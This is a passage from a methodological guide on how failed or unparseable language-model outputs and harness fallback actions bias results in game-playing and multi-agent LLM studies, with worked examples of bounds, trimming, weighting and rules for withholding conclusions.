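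In Strategic Claim, the defaults changed which moves were worth making. Against a player that always claims 1 and challenges claims of 5 or more, a bluff helps only someone holding a 1, who can safely claim 2, 3 or 4 and win instead of tying. A player holding a 2 or a 3 already wins with an honest claim. An opponent that learned this from the history would have no reason to bluff on two of the three low numbers, although the equilibrium bluffing rate is two in three. Its bluffing rate would reflect valid moves that it chose itself, but would be a poor guide to how it plays against an opponent that reasons about its moves.

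### How many runs contain no failure

If a run contains n calls and each fails independently with probability f, the chance that the run contains no failure is:

P(clean run) = (1 − f)^n

| Failure rate per call | Clean runs of 30 calls | Clean runs of 200 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 82% |
| 1% | 74% | 13% |
| 5% | 21% | under 0.01% |

At a failure rate of 1 percent per call, 87 percent of 200-call runs would contain at least one failure. Even at 0.4 percent, the rate Downes and colleagues gave for their naming simulation, only about 45 percent of such runs would be clean. Keeping 90 percent of them clean would require a rate of no more than about one failure in 1,900 calls. For this purpose, f should count only the failures that reach the game. If a retry with an unchanged prompt succeeds, the other players see an ordinary move, although the selection problems of retries remain.

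The formula gives the number of runs a failure could have affected, but not how badly it affected them. A substituted move can affect its own round and every later one, so a substitution in the first round can change more of the game than one in the last.

Real failures are seldom independent. They tend to cluster in particular models, prompts or runs, and when they concentrate in some runs, more runs are clean than the formula predicts. The prisoner's dilemma data are an extreme case. Empty replies made up 12.6 percent of decisions across all the games. Each game had 30 decisions, so the formula predicts that 1.7 percent of games would be clean. At least 63 percent were clean, because nearly all the empty replies came from one model.

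That helps comparisons among the other six models, but not comparisons with Kimi. A rule that discarded every game with a failure would remove most of Kimi's games, and the few left might be unusual, perhaps because they needed little reasoning. Clustering within runs also matters. If the failure rate rises as the history grows, the chance of a clean run is the product of the separate chances, (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) and so on, which is slightly lower than the formula gives for the average rate. Researchers who have the logs should count the clean runs in each condition, and use the formula only to plan a study or judge a paper that reports only f.

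### What each fallback action does to the result

No fallback action is neutral. Each makes the model look more like some kind of player, and the other players may treat it accordingly.

| Fallback action | Example or typical setting | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed move | "Defect" in Pechon-Elkins and Chun | The model seems to have a settled strategy |
| A random legal move | Hide-and-seek in *Beyond Successful Play* | Results move toward chance |
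| Silence | Games of discussion and accusation | The player seems passive or evasive |
| Repeat the last estimate | Group estimates in *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* | Opinions seem more stable than they are |
| Do nothing | Bomb defusal in *GPTNT* | Errors turn into delay |
| A preset safe plan | Simulated markets and organisations | The population seems cautious |
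| Drop the round | Coordination games in *Byzantine Cheap Talk* | Easy rounds are over-represented |
| Forfeit the game | Chess and other games with strict rules | Reliability counts as skill |

A random move is often the least bad substitute, since it favours no particular action. In hide-and-seek, where two players choose between two options and one of them wins by matching, a random move earns zero on average against any opponent. Random substitutes therefore pull a model's average score towards zero, whether it is winning or losing. Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model in *Beyond Successful Play*, had 1,184 random moves substituted in 12,000 structured decisions, enough to pull its average score roughly a tenth of the way to zero. Random moves also give an opponent that learns from past play false information about the model.

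In games such as Werewolf, players talk to work out who is lying. They may treat a player's silence as evidence and accuse them, so an empty reply can get a player voted out.

*Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* studies whether 50 agents come to agree, and repeating an agent's last estimate when its calls fail can directly affect the result. The agent's estimate stops changing, but its neighbours continue to take it into account. In the version where each agent sees seven neighbours on either side of a ring, a frozen estimate can influence every other agent within four turns. It would slow a panel that was converging, and would make a stable disagreement look more stable.

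In *GPTNT*, replacing an unreadable reply with "do nothing" affects the diagnosis of why a pair of models failed. A pair can lose by making three mistakes or by running out of time. The paper attributes the first to acting on a wrong belief and the second to failing to communicate or act efficiently. Doing nothing uses up time but can never be a mistake on the bomb, so parse failures would look like inefficiency. None of the tested models defused a bomb in real time, so how they lost is a large part of the evidence.

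Forfeiting keeps substituted moves out of the game, so they can't affect later play, but it makes the score depend heavily on rare errors. A player that makes an illegal move 1 percent of the time and forfeits at the first one will forfeit about a third of its 40-move games, however well it plays otherwise. That may be right for a tournament, but a study of chess skill should report forfeits separately from games lost on the board.

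A fallback is most misleading when it matches the correct answer. Pechon-Elkins and Chun included a sealed-bid auction as a control because a player can bid well without reasoning about anyone's beliefs. When the parser could not read a bid, it entered half the player's private value, which is the equilibrium bid. Kimi gave no usable reply in 88.8 percent of its auction decisions but scored as a nearly ideal bidder. A second fallback, which took the first number in the text as the bid, overwrote 1 to 11 percent of the bids of three other models.

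In a study of behaviour, stopping the run at the failed decision is usually better than substituting an action, because everything recorded up to that point is genuine. If the run has to continue, the fallback should be an action that works against the hypothesis, such as "cooperate" in a study that expects a model to be hostile. This protects only against the substitute's direct effect, since nobody can be sure how the other players will respond to it.

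### Why one study ran its conditions again

In *Beyond Successful Play*, language models play 50 rounds of hide-and-seek against algorithms, most of which adjust to the moves they have seen. An old, faulty parser contaminated the results for Gemma 4 as the hider with reasoning switched on, and the researchers had to deal with this after the games were over.

A better parser might have recovered Gemma's intended moves from the stored replies, but it could not have shown how the games would have gone, because the opponents had already adjusted to the wrong moves and Gemma's later prompts contained them. The researchers declared the old results invalid and ran Gemma again against all six opponents, with 20 matches against each. Every new condition first had to pass a trial of ten decisions, and failed trials did not count as results.

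Repairs are much safer when they happen before the move reaches the opponent. For another model, Qwen3.6, the harness could recover an action from malformed JSON if it contained exactly one complete field for the final action. It did so 24 times in 5,000 decisions across five conditions. The opponent then responded to the action in the model's own text, so the repair didn't add a move to the history that the model hadn't written.

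The new Gemma games still contained 84 random moves in 6,000 decisions, including 30 in the 1,000 decisions against the most sophisticated opponent. The researchers kept these moves in the scores and reported the counts. At the 3 percent rate seen against that opponent, only about 22 percent of 50-round matches would contain no random move if failures were independent. The paper accurately describes a score that includes random moves as the performance of the deployed system, but such a score is weaker evidence of how Gemma itself reasons about opponents.

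Running the conditions again also makes comparisons harder. The new games used different software from some of the older games reported alongside them, so a difference between Gemma with and without reasoning could come partly from the software. The researchers acknowledge this and do not treat the two Gemma conditions as a controlled pair.

Other parts of the study avoid the problem by using fixed histories. The model reads a recorded game and predicts the next move, but its prediction does not change the record. The harness can therefore leave a failed prediction missing or retry it without affecting later rounds.

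When each prompt contains the model's own previous output, an invalid output also blocks the predictions that depend on it. In one such test, two invalid outputs in the second of ten rounds blocked 16 later predictions. The researchers gave all 18 missing predictions the largest possible error, which raised the average error from 0.070 to 0.098. They did not fill the gap with a correct value. In a similar test of GPT-5.4, seven replies that hit a length limit blocked another 14. Retries completed all 360 planned outputs, and the paper reports that result separately from the 339 that were valid without retries.

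## Test whether the conclusion depends on invalid outputs

Researchers can test whether a conclusion depends on invalid outputs by counting the failures, comparing failure rates, trying other handling rules, calculating how much the missing choices could change the result, and running the harness with an agent that always fails.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model cooperates more under prompt A than under prompt B. The researcher writes 400 versions of the one-round prisoner's dilemma, half with a simple story around the choice and half with a complicated one, and randomly assigns half of each kind to each prompt. The model makes one choice per trial and never sees its earlier trials, so a failure in one trial can't affect another.

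The claim is about what the model would choose if every reply were valid (the all-valid estimand).

### Count failures by condition, cause and round

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 200 | 200 |
| Cut off at the token limit | 4 | 47 |
| Wrong format | 6 | 3 |
| Valid | 190 | 150 |
| Cooperative | 133 (70% of valid) | 90 (60% of valid) |
| Failures in simple scenarios | 0 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
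| Failures in complicated scenarios | 10 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

Among valid outputs, the model cooperates 10 percentage points more often under prompt A than under prompt B. However, its outputs are invalid five times as often under prompt B, mostly because it runs out of tokens in complicated scenarios. The missing choices under prompt B therefore come largely from trials with long reasoning, in which the model may choose differently.

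For a repeated game, the table should also count failures by round, which would have exposed the rise in Kimi K2 Thinking's empty replies.

A table like this takes little work and often helps identify the cause, but it will contain any errors the parser made and can't show what the model would have chosen.

### Compare failure rates with the run as the unit

The failure rate is 5 percent under prompt A and 25 percent under prompt B. The 20-point difference has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 13 to 27 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

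This interval treats the trials as independent, which is reasonable when each one is a separate run. Decisions within a repeated game are usually not independent. The data in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* contain 826,990 decisions from 51,906 trials, or about 16 per trial, and most of the trials are games of several rounds. If failures always affected a whole game at once, 16 decisions from the same game would provide no more information than one, and a margin of error calculated from the number of decisions would be about four times too narrow.

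*Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* avoids this mistake in its main comparisons by resampling whole trials, drawing them at random with replacement 20,000 times to see how much each result varied. The researchers also shuffled the condition labels among trials to see how often chance alone produced a difference as large as the observed one. Both methods work just as well for the share of failed outputs in each run.

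A non-significant difference in failure rates does not rule out that failures drove a study's result, because the study may be too small to detect a real difference. With 20 trials per prompt, the same failure rates would mean one failure under prompt A and five under prompt B. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of 0.18 for that difference, which most researchers would call non-significant.

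A comparison between two prompts can be heavily biased even when their failure rates are identical. Suppose the model chooses to cooperate in 120 of 200 trials under each prompt, and 50 replies fail under each. If the failed replies were all defections under prompt A and all cooperation under prompt B, the valid outputs would show 80 percent cooperation for A and 47 percent for B, a 33-point gap due entirely to which replies failed.

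### Recompute the result under other handling rules

The researcher can apply several rules for handling invalid outputs to the same stored outputs. The intervals below cover only sampling error. The random-move row uses the average result of random choices.

| Handling rule | Prompt A | Prompt B | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude | 70.0% | 60.0% | +10.0 | −0.2 to +20.2 |
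| Enter "defect" | 66.5% | 45.0% | +21.5 | +12.0 to +31.0 |
| Enter a random move | 69.0% | 57.5% | +11.5 | +2.1 to +20.9 |
| Enter "cooperate" | 71.5% | 70.0% | +1.5 | −7.4 to +10.4 |

Prompt A is ahead under every rule, but the size of its lead varies. The lead is large and clearly significant when invalid outputs default to "defect", borderline significant when they are excluded, and close to zero when they default to "cooperate".

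Some of these rules are more defensible than others. For a claim about the model's disposition, excluding failures is a reasonable starting point, while substituting a fixed move is a stress test rather than a serious guess about the missing choices. Researchers should list the rules they consider defensible before they see the results, and report the results under each one.

The conclusion depends on invalid outputs if the result changes between defensible rules for handling them. It may still depend on them even if the result stays the same, because each rule above treats the two prompts alike. None of the four rules covers the possibility that the failed replies were mostly defections under prompt A and mostly cooperation under prompt B.

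For repeated games, where a substituted action can change later moves, the researcher has to run the games again under each rule.

### Two results that did not change

Downes and colleagues ran this test in the naming game they rebuilt. In each run, 24 agents, all played by Claude Sonnet 4.6, met in pairs and each chose the letter M or Q. Each gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The main result was the share of runs in which the group settled on M.

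The baseline retried failed replies before picking a letter at random, while the alternative picked at random immediately. The groups settled on M in 7 of 20 runs under both rules.

This test had little chance of finding a difference. At a failure rate of 0.4 percent, a typical run of 200 calls averaged less than one failure. With 20 runs per version, the margin of error on the difference is about 30 points. Both rules also fall back to a random letter, so the comparison tests the retries more than the fallback. A fallback that always chose M would have been a harder test.

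The experiment could detect a very large effect. When the researchers told the model it was playing the game, instead of asking it to predict a player's choice, all 20 runs settled on M. Their result is therefore good evidence that rare failures did not have an effect that large under these two rules, but it doesn't show what would happen if failures were common.

The clock task in *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* also passed a check. In it, 50 agents repeatedly estimate a time of day. The researchers call a panel "synchronised" if the agents settle on nearly the same time, and "twisted" if neighbours agree closely but the panel's estimates cancel out, as they do when spread all the way round the clock.

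When the researchers added back the estimates that the harness had reused after failed calls, none of the 228 main trials changed label. The study's measure of uneven local agreement, which runs from 0 to 1, changed by at most 0.027. No condition had an average failure rate above 3.18 percent. The check covers only how the researchers summarised the data.

In the study's other task, agents scored a short passage from 1 to 100. Including reused estimates did not change these results either, but this check tested nothing because the 112 trials in the analysis contained no reused estimates.

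The researchers started with 135 judging trials. Of these, 23 produced no usable data, and they excluded four more that lacked valid replies at important points or for several turns in a row. They replaced only those four, in two cases with a longer timeout. A fifth of the original trials had dropped out before the check began. These losses matter most if they were concentrated in one condition. The main comparison of passage scores between two networks used only 15 trials per network, so a few missing trials on one side could affect it.

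### Calculate worst-case bounds

Instead of choosing one value for the missing choices, a researcher can calculate the result for every possible value. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, explains how to do this without any assumption about why data are missing. For a choice between two actions, the limits are:

lowest possible cooperation rate = cooperative outputs ÷ all trials

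highest possible cooperation rate = (cooperative outputs + invalid outputs) ÷ all trials

Under prompt A, the rate lies between 66.5 percent (133/200) and 71.5 percent (143/200). Under prompt B, it lies between 45 percent (90/200) and 70 percent (140/200). The width of each range equals that prompt's failure rate.

The smallest possible difference is A's lowest rate minus B's highest, and the largest is A's highest minus B's lowest, so the difference lies between −3.5 and +26.5 points. The model probably cooperates more under prompt A, but it could cooperate more under prompt B.

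For prompt B to match prompt A's cooperation rate, the model would have had to cooperate in at least 43 of the 50 failed trials under B. That is 86 percent, compared with 60 percent of the valid trials under B, and it assumes the model would have defected in all 10 failed trials under A. If it would have cooperated in 7 of those 10, matching its valid rate under A, it would have had to cooperate in all 50 failed trials under B. A reader who finds this implausible can reasonably lean towards the conclusion that prompt A produces more cooperation, but the bounds don't show how likely any value in the range is.

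Collecting more trials at the same failure rates would not narrow this range. Manski distinguishes between uncertainty due to a small sample, which shrinks as data accumulate, and uncertainty about things the data don't contain, which does not. With 20,000 trials per prompt and the same percentages, the bounds would still be −3.5 and +26.5.

The method also works for amounts with a known minimum and maximum. If players offer between 0 and 10 coins and a quarter of the offers are missing, the average offer could fall anywhere within a range 2.5 coins wide. If bids have no upper limit, even one missing bid could make the average arbitrarily high. The median may still have useful limits if more than half of the bids are valid. With a quarter missing, the median lies between roughly the 33rd and 67th percentiles of the valid bids.

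In a repeated game, a simple approach is to treat every run with a substituted action as missing, but the resulting range can be very wide. At a failure rate of 1 percent per call, the clean-run formula implies that 26 percent of 30-call runs contain a failure, so the range for each condition's average spans 26 percent of the scale.

### Compare the cases that are valid under both prompts

Lee (2008) developed a narrower kind of bound (*Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*) while studying the Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people. Administrators randomly chose which applicants could enrol. But people have a wage only if they have a job, and the programme affected who was employed. Four years later, about 61 percent of the group with access to training had a recorded wage, compared with 57 percent of the control group.

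The worst-case bounds on the programme's effect on log wages ran from −0.75 to +0.80, a range that includes wages falling by about half and wages more than doubling. Lee's trimming bounds ran from −0.02 to +0.09. They were narrower because Lee compared only people who would have had a job with or without the programme, and made an assumption about who those people were.

The same method works for the two prompts:

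1. Assume that every scenario with a valid reply under prompt B would also have a valid reply under prompt A.
2. All 150 valid outputs under prompt B then come from scenarios that are valid under both prompts. Since the researcher assigned scenarios at random, about 150 of the 190 valid outputs under prompt A should also come from such scenarios. The other 40 come from scenarios that are valid only under A.
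3. Nobody knows which 40 those are, so remove the 40 that would change the result most. Removing 40 cooperative outputs leaves 93 of 150, or 62.0 percent. Removing 40 defections leaves 133 of 150, or 88.7 percent.
4. Subtract prompt B's 60.0 percent.

The difference lies between +2.0 and +28.7 points. In Lee's general formula, the share to remove is the difference in validity rates divided by the higher rate, which here is (0.95 − 0.75) ÷ 0.95, or about 21 percent of A's valid outputs.

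The whole range is now positive, but it covers only the scenarios that would be valid under both prompts, about three-quarters of the total. The model might behave differently in the complicated scenarios that make it run out of tokens, so the result does not support a claim about all 400 scenarios.

The positive sign also depends on the assumption in the first step, which statisticians call monotonicity: switching from prompt B to prompt A can make a failed reply valid but never makes a valid reply fail. This is plausible if prompt B is prompt A with a long history added, because the extra text mainly uses up tokens.

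Monotonicity is much less plausible if the prompts fail for different reasons. Suppose prompt A requires JSON and prompt B asks for a move on the last line. Prompt A would cause some formatting mistakes that prompt B would not, and prompt B might run out of tokens on scenarios that A handles. A sentence might also trigger refusals under only one prompt. In the failure table, prompt A has six formatting failures and prompt B has three, which is a reason to doubt monotonicity.

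Lee describes an alternative by Zhang and Rubin that does not assume monotonicity. If 5 percent of scenarios fail under prompt A and 25 percent under prompt B, at least 70 percent, or 140 of every 200, must be valid under both. The researcher removes 50 valid outputs from A and 10 from B, again choosing those that would change the result most. Cooperation is then between 59.3 and 95.0 percent for A and between 57.1 and 64.3 percent for B. The difference lies between −5.0 and +37.9 points, so its sign is no longer certain. This method gives no useful range unless the two validity rates add up to more than 100 percent.

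Monotonicity could not be tested directly in the Job Corps study, but agent researchers can test it by running the same scenarios several times under both prompts. If a scenario repeatedly fails under A and succeeds under B, the assumption is wrong.

If monotonicity holds and the failure rates are equal, both prompts' valid outputs come from the same kind of scenario, and there is nothing to trim. The earlier example with a spurious 33-point gap violated this assumption, because each prompt failed on scenarios that the other could handle. When the rates are equal, Lee suggests comparing the recorded characteristics of the valid cases as a partial check. If one prompt's valid outputs come from complicated scenarios much more often than the other's, the assumption is probably wrong. A match does not prove the assumption right, because the scenarios may differ in unrecorded ways.

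### Add sampling error to the bounds

Each end of the range is an estimate based on percentages observed in 200 trials per prompt, so it needs its own margin of error, which the bounds so far don't include.

| Comparison | Estimate or range | With sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Valid outputs only | +10.0 | −0.2 to +20.2 |
| Worst-case bounds, all scenarios | −3.5 to +26.5 | −11.2 to +34.3 |
| Trimming bounds, scenarios valid under both | +2.0 to +28.7 | −7.9 to +40.2 |

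For the two sets of bounds, the last column extends each end outward by 1.64 standard errors, instead of the 1.96 usually used for a 95 percent interval. The smaller multiplier is enough because the true difference cannot be close to both ends of a wide range. Lee recommends this approach, which comes from Imbens and Manski, when the aim is to cover the true effect rather than the whole range of possible effects.

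The standard errors are about 4.7 points for the worst-case bounds and between 6 and 7 points for the trimming bounds. The trimming bounds have larger errors because they use fewer outputs and because the number of outputs to remove is an estimate. In repeated games, researchers can estimate the standard errors by resampling whole runs and recalculating the bounds each time.

The trimming bounds therefore do not establish that the model cooperates more under prompt A, even if monotonicity holds. At the same rates, it would take about 5,000 trials per prompt to raise the lower end of the interval above zero. With the worst-case bounds, the lower end would stay at or below zero however many trials were run.

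### What weighting and imputation assume

Researchers often want one estimate instead of a range, so they weight the valid outputs or fill in the missing ones. Both methods usually assume that the outputs are missing at random, which means that among trials with the same recorded characteristics, such as the prompt and type of scenario, failure does not depend on the choice the model would have made. Failure rates can still differ between prompts or types of scenario.

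Under prompt B, the model cooperated in 63 of 90 valid simple scenarios (70 percent) and 27 of 60 valid complicated ones (45 percent). Excluding failures gives too little weight to the complicated scenarios, because 40 of 100 failed, compared with 10 of 100 simple ones. Counting each valid complicated output 100/60 times and each valid simple one 100/90 times corrects this. The estimated cooperation rate for prompt B then falls from 60 to 57.5 percent.

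Imputation gives the same answer as weighting here. Assuming that the model would have cooperated in 70 percent of the failed simple scenarios and 45 percent of the failed complicated ones adds 25 cooperative choices to the 90 observed. Cooperation under prompt A was 70 percent in both types of scenario, so weighting doesn't change it, and the difference between the prompts grows from 10 to 12.5 points.

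The weighted estimate is better than simple exclusion if the assumption is right. If failure still depends on the unseen choice, the outputs are missing not at random, and weighting can make the estimate worse. Suppose the model reasons for longer when it is going to cooperate, and would have cooperated in 28 of the 40 failed complicated scenarios. If the failed simple scenarios matched the valid ones and prompt A's rate is 70 percent, the true rate under prompt B would be 62.5 percent and the true difference would be 7.5 points. Exclusion gives a difference of 10 points and weighting gives 12.5 points, so weighting has the larger error.

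Manski points out that observed data alone can never reject the assumption that missing outcomes resemble observed ones. Adding more recorded characteristics may make this assumption more plausible but cannot prove it.

Researchers who weight or impute should therefore show how their results change if the assumption is wrong. For example, they can vary the assumed cooperation rate in the failed trials under prompt B from 0 to 100 percent and mark the point where the difference between the prompts disappears. If the failed trials under prompt A had the same cooperation rate as its valid trials, the difference would disappear only at 100 percent.

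### Run an agent that always fails

For the last test, the researcher replaces the language model with a program that returns an empty reply to every call, then runs the complete harness and analysis. Any apparent finding must then come from the fallback actions, the other players or the analysis code. The researcher should repeat the test with cut-off sentences, illegal moves and refusals if the harness handles them differently from empty replies. The researcher can do all of this before the study begins.

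In Pechon-Elkins and Chun's harness, an agent that never answered would have defected in every round of the prisoner's dilemma, so it would have scored as highly responsive to payoffs on their statistic. In the auction, it would have bid the equilibrium amount every time. A short test of the harness with empty replies could have revealed both problems before the researchers paid for any model calls.

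The test would also be useful for *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels*. In the clock task, the harness gives each agent a starting estimate, and these estimates run in order around the clock. If an agent fails on its first turn, the harness records the starting estimate and keeps repeating it if later calls fail. In the two ring networks used for the study's main comparison of reasoning effort, this starting pattern already meets the study's definition of "twisted". A panel that always failed would therefore count as twisted if the analysis includes reused estimates.

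All 20 panels of GPT-5 mini with higher reasoning effort were labelled "twisted". Failures were too rare to explain this, and the main analysis leaves reused estimates out of each agent's summary. But reusing estimates after failures pushes a panel towards one of the study's main findings, so a higher failure rate would be a serious concern. The opposite finding, that panels synchronise after the researchers rewire the network, is less vulnerable to this problem because agents that never change their estimates cannot come to agree.

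The researchers ran two related tests, one with agents that answered at random and one with agents that copied a random neighbour. Both produced uneven local agreement without a language model, so unevenness alone is not evidence of an effect specific to language models. Neither reproduced the pattern the researchers call "chimera-like", in which some neighbourhoods agree very closely and others do not. The tests did not examine the harness's own fallback.

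An agent that always fails shows only the most extreme case, not how often real models fail or how a single failure affects a cooperative game already in progress. A program with a known strategy can help measure the effect of individual failures. If the program always cooperates and the researcher makes it fail at the observed rates of 5 and 25 percent, replacing the failed outputs with "defect" is alone enough to produce a 20-point gap in recorded cooperation. In a repeated game, the same test would also include the other players' responses to the substituted moves.

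## Decide when to withhold the conclusion

In the example with prompts A and B, the model cooperated 10 points more often under prompt A among valid outputs, but the worst-case bounds ran from −3.5 to +26.5 points. The researcher has to decide whether to claim that prompt A makes the model more cooperative.

If a researcher can't tell from the data whether a result reflects the model's behaviour or the way the harness handled invalid outputs, they should leave any claim based on that result out of the title, abstract and conclusions. A caveat in an appendix is not enough, because many readers will see only the abstract.

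### Conditions that block a claim

Any one of these conditions is enough to block a claim about how a model behaves:

1. Nobody can tell substituted actions from chosen ones. The recorded cooperation rate is then an unknown mixture of the model's choices and the programmer's default. Stored raw text can sometimes repair this, as it did for Pechon-Elkins and Chun.
2. Raw outputs or denominators are missing. Without the raw text, nobody can check the parser. Without the number of attempted decisions, nobody can calculate a failure rate or bounds.
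3. The conclusion changes under another defensible handling rule. The result then depends on a choice the researcher made, and the data give no reason to prefer that choice. The other rule has to suit the same estimand, so a claim about a deployed product survives even if excluding failures would change it.
4. The bounds include a value that would overturn the claim. For "A cooperates more than B", that value is zero. For "A cooperates at least 5 points more", it is anything below 5.
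5. The fallback action is the outcome being measured. If a study of cooperation enters "defect" after a failure, every failure counts as evidence of hostility. The block remains until the researcher has removed those actions and allowed for the missing choices.
6. Substituted actions altered later behaviour in enough runs to matter. Deleting the substituted rows does not restore the moves that the players would otherwise have made.

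Even a study of how fragile simulations are can count parser failures as one of the choices it measures. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), two copies of GPT-5.2 played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with cooperation as the main outcome. The prompt described each player as a strategic participant who wants to maximise its payoff. When the researchers wrote this description as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, cooperation fell from 98.2 to 23.0 percent. The harness enters "defect" if it cannot parse a reply after one retry, and the paper does not report how often this happened.

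Failures alone could produce this fall only if they were common. Suppose the model never chooses to defect first. If the players ignore each other's defections, cooperation drops to 23 percent only when 77 percent of decisions fail. If neither player ever forgives a defection, a failure rate of about 19 percent is enough, because the first failure ends cooperation for the rest of the game. Even 19 percent seems unlikely for a short JSON reply from GPT-5.2, so the fallback probably did not cause most of the fall. The harness flags every reply it cannot parse, so a count for each condition would settle the question. Without that count, the 75-point difference cannot be attributed to the model alone.

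### A quick screen for separate trials

When an outcome lies between 0 and 1, a reader can often judge the effect of failures from two numbers, the failure rates f_A and f_B. Each condition's worst-case range is as wide as its failure rate, so the range for the difference between the conditions is as wide as the two rates added together:

width of the range = f_A + f_B

Suppose the valid-only rates are 70 and 60 percent and 1 percent of outputs fail in each condition. The all-valid rate is between 69.3 and 70.3 percent in the first condition and between 59.4 and 60.4 percent in the second. The difference is therefore between 8.9 and 10.9 points, a range 2 points wide.

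The valid-only difference always lies inside this range, and so does the as-recorded difference if each fallback action scores between 0 and 1. So neither figure can differ from the all-valid difference by more than the sum of the failure rates. If a paper reports a 10-point difference between separate trials and its failure rates add up to less than 10 points, the missing choices cannot have reversed the direction of the difference.

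A study that fails this screen may still pass once the researcher calculates the bounds themselves. The valid-only rates stay at 70 and 60 percent throughout the table.

| Failure rate in each condition | Sum of failure rates | Possible difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 points | +8.9 to +10.9 |
| 5% | 10 points | +4.5 to +14.5 |
| 9% | 18 points | +0.1 to +18.1 |
| 20% | 40 points | −12.0 to +28.0 |

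The direction of the result is safe up to a failure rate of about 9 percent in each condition, but the quick screen gives a clear pass only below 5 percent.

These ranges do not include sampling error. With 200 trials per condition and 1 percent of outputs missing, the margin of error on the difference is more than 9 points, so the small sample is a much bigger problem than the failures. The screen also assumes that the parser read the valid outputs correctly.

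For an outcome on another scale, the width of the range is the sum of the failure rates times the difference between the highest and lowest possible values. If payoffs run from 0 to 5 points and each condition has a 1 percent failure rate, the range is 0.1 points wide.

### Count affected runs in games and simulations

In a game, the failure rate per call can make the screen far too optimistic, because one substituted move can change many later ones.

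For interactive studies, f should be the share of runs with at least one substituted action. The table uses the clean-run formula, which assumes independent failures, and gives both conditions the same failure rate.

| Failure rate per call | Width for separate trials | Width for runs of 30 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 points | 5.9 points |
| 1% | 2 points | 52 points |
| 5% | 10 points | 157 points |

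A difference between two rates must lie between −100 and +100 percentage points, so a range 157 points wide rules out very little. Researchers who have the logs should use the actual number of affected runs.

They can narrow the range by keeping the moves made before the failure. In the 15-round game where the harness enters a defection for A in round six, the players chose all ten moves in the first five rounds, and B chose its round-six move before it could see A's. All 11 of these moves were cooperative, so the cooperation rate without the failure would have been between 37 and 100 percent. Treating the whole game as missing would widen that range to between 0 and 100 percent. Averaging the narrower ranges over every run therefore gives tighter bounds, and a failure near the end of a game widens them only slightly.

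Substituted actions affect enough runs to matter when the resulting range includes a value that would overturn the claim. The same calculation can set a target before the study starts. For a 10-point difference to pass the quick screen, fewer than 5 percent of runs in each condition should contain a substitution. If each run has 30 calls, no more than about one call in 585 can fail.

### Why one percentage cannot serve every study

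The failure rate that should block a conclusion depends on the size of the claimed difference and the length of each run. A fixed rule such as "reject any study with more than 5 percent failures" would therefore let through bad claims and block good ones. When trials are separate, a failure rate of 5 percent in each condition can easily reverse a 3-point difference between conditions, but not a 30-point difference. In a long game, failures on 5 percent of moves can affect most of the runs.

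The limit also depends on the wording of the claim. Suppose the cooperation rates among valid choices are 70 and 60 percent, and 1 percent of choices are missing in each condition because of failures. Whatever those missing choices would have been, the difference is at least 8.9 points. This supports a claim that one condition produces at least 5 points more cooperation, but not a claim that it produces at least 10 points more.

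Ye and colleagues ask researchers to choose a tolerance for each claim and do not set a maximum failure rate. Users also choose Inspect AI's error limit, which is meant to stop a faulty evaluation, not to show whether a finding is sound.

Education research does have numerical limits, and setting them took a lot of evidence. The What Works Clearinghouse, a US federal programme that reviews studies of teaching methods and school programmes, calls the loss of participants' results "attrition". Version 5.0 of its handbook (2022) measures it in two ways: overall attrition is the share of all assigned participants with no measured outcome, and differential attrition is the gap between the two groups' rates. In the example with prompts A and B, overall attrition would be 15 percent and differential attrition 20 percentage points.

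Reviewers consider the overall and differential attrition rates together. A draft standards handbook by the What Works Clearinghouse (2017) has a table of the highest differential rate allowed at each overall rate. These limits are meant to keep the potential bias below 0.05 standard deviations, or roughly 2.4 percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome that averages about 65 percent.

These limits come from a model of how strongly attrition is related to outcomes, discussed by Deke and Chiang (2017), and are not worst-case bounds. What Works Clearinghouse's *Assessing Attrition Bias* drew on three large education trials to choose realistic values for that model. Those trials show how pupils who miss a test differ from pupils who take it, but not how a language model's truncated replies differ from its complete ones, so agent researchers should not borrow the figures.

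Several of the handbook's other rules do carry over.

| Rule for education trials | Equivalent for agent studies |
|---|---|
| An outcome that researchers filled in counts as missing. | A fallback action counts as a failure, even if the data file has no gaps. |
| Losses from a natural disaster do not count as attrition if they are likely to affect both groups in the same way. | Researchers may set aside a provider outage that affected both conditions equally, but not one that affected mainly one condition. |
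| Excluding pupils because of something the programme may have changed compromises the trial. | Excluding truncated replies compromises a comparison between prompts that change the length of replies. |
| Reviewers assess lost schools and lost pupils separately. | Researchers report lost runs and failed calls separately. |
| Reviewers who cannot justify the optimistic limits use the cautious ones. | Researchers assume that failures are related to the condition unless they have a reason to think otherwise. |

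A randomised trial with high attrition can't receive the What Works Clearinghouse's top rating, but it can still receive the next one, usually by showing that the groups it analysed were similar at the start. A rule for withholding conclusions from an agent study should likewise block only the strongest conclusion and still allow a weaker one that the evidence supports.

### Limit the block to what the failures affected

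If models answer separate questions, one model's failures block only its own row in the results. The ranking of the other models still stands, but none of them can be called the best of the whole group, because the blocked model might be better.

In a game, the block also has to cover opponents' moves against the blocked model, such as Kimi K2 Thinking, but not their moves in other games.

Sometimes the researcher needs to withhold only one comparison. The comparison between prompts A and B is unreliable mostly because 25 percent of outputs failed under B. If a third prompt had a failure rate of 1 percent and a cooperation rate of 40 percent, the researcher could still claim that prompt A produces more cooperation than the third prompt, subject to sampling error.

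A claim fails entirely if it depends on every row, or if the blocked row was its only support. For example, the correlation that Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew depended on all seven models. A claim about reasoning models in general would also fail if the study had tested only one and most of that model's replies were empty.

If parse failures turned out to explain the fall in cooperation in the experiment by Ye and colleagues, the researchers could no longer say that GPT-5.2 chooses differently when its persona is a list. They would not have to withhold their broader argument, that small implementation choices can change a simulation's results, because a parser's default is also an implementation choice.

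Researchers can still publish a good deal when they withhold a claim:

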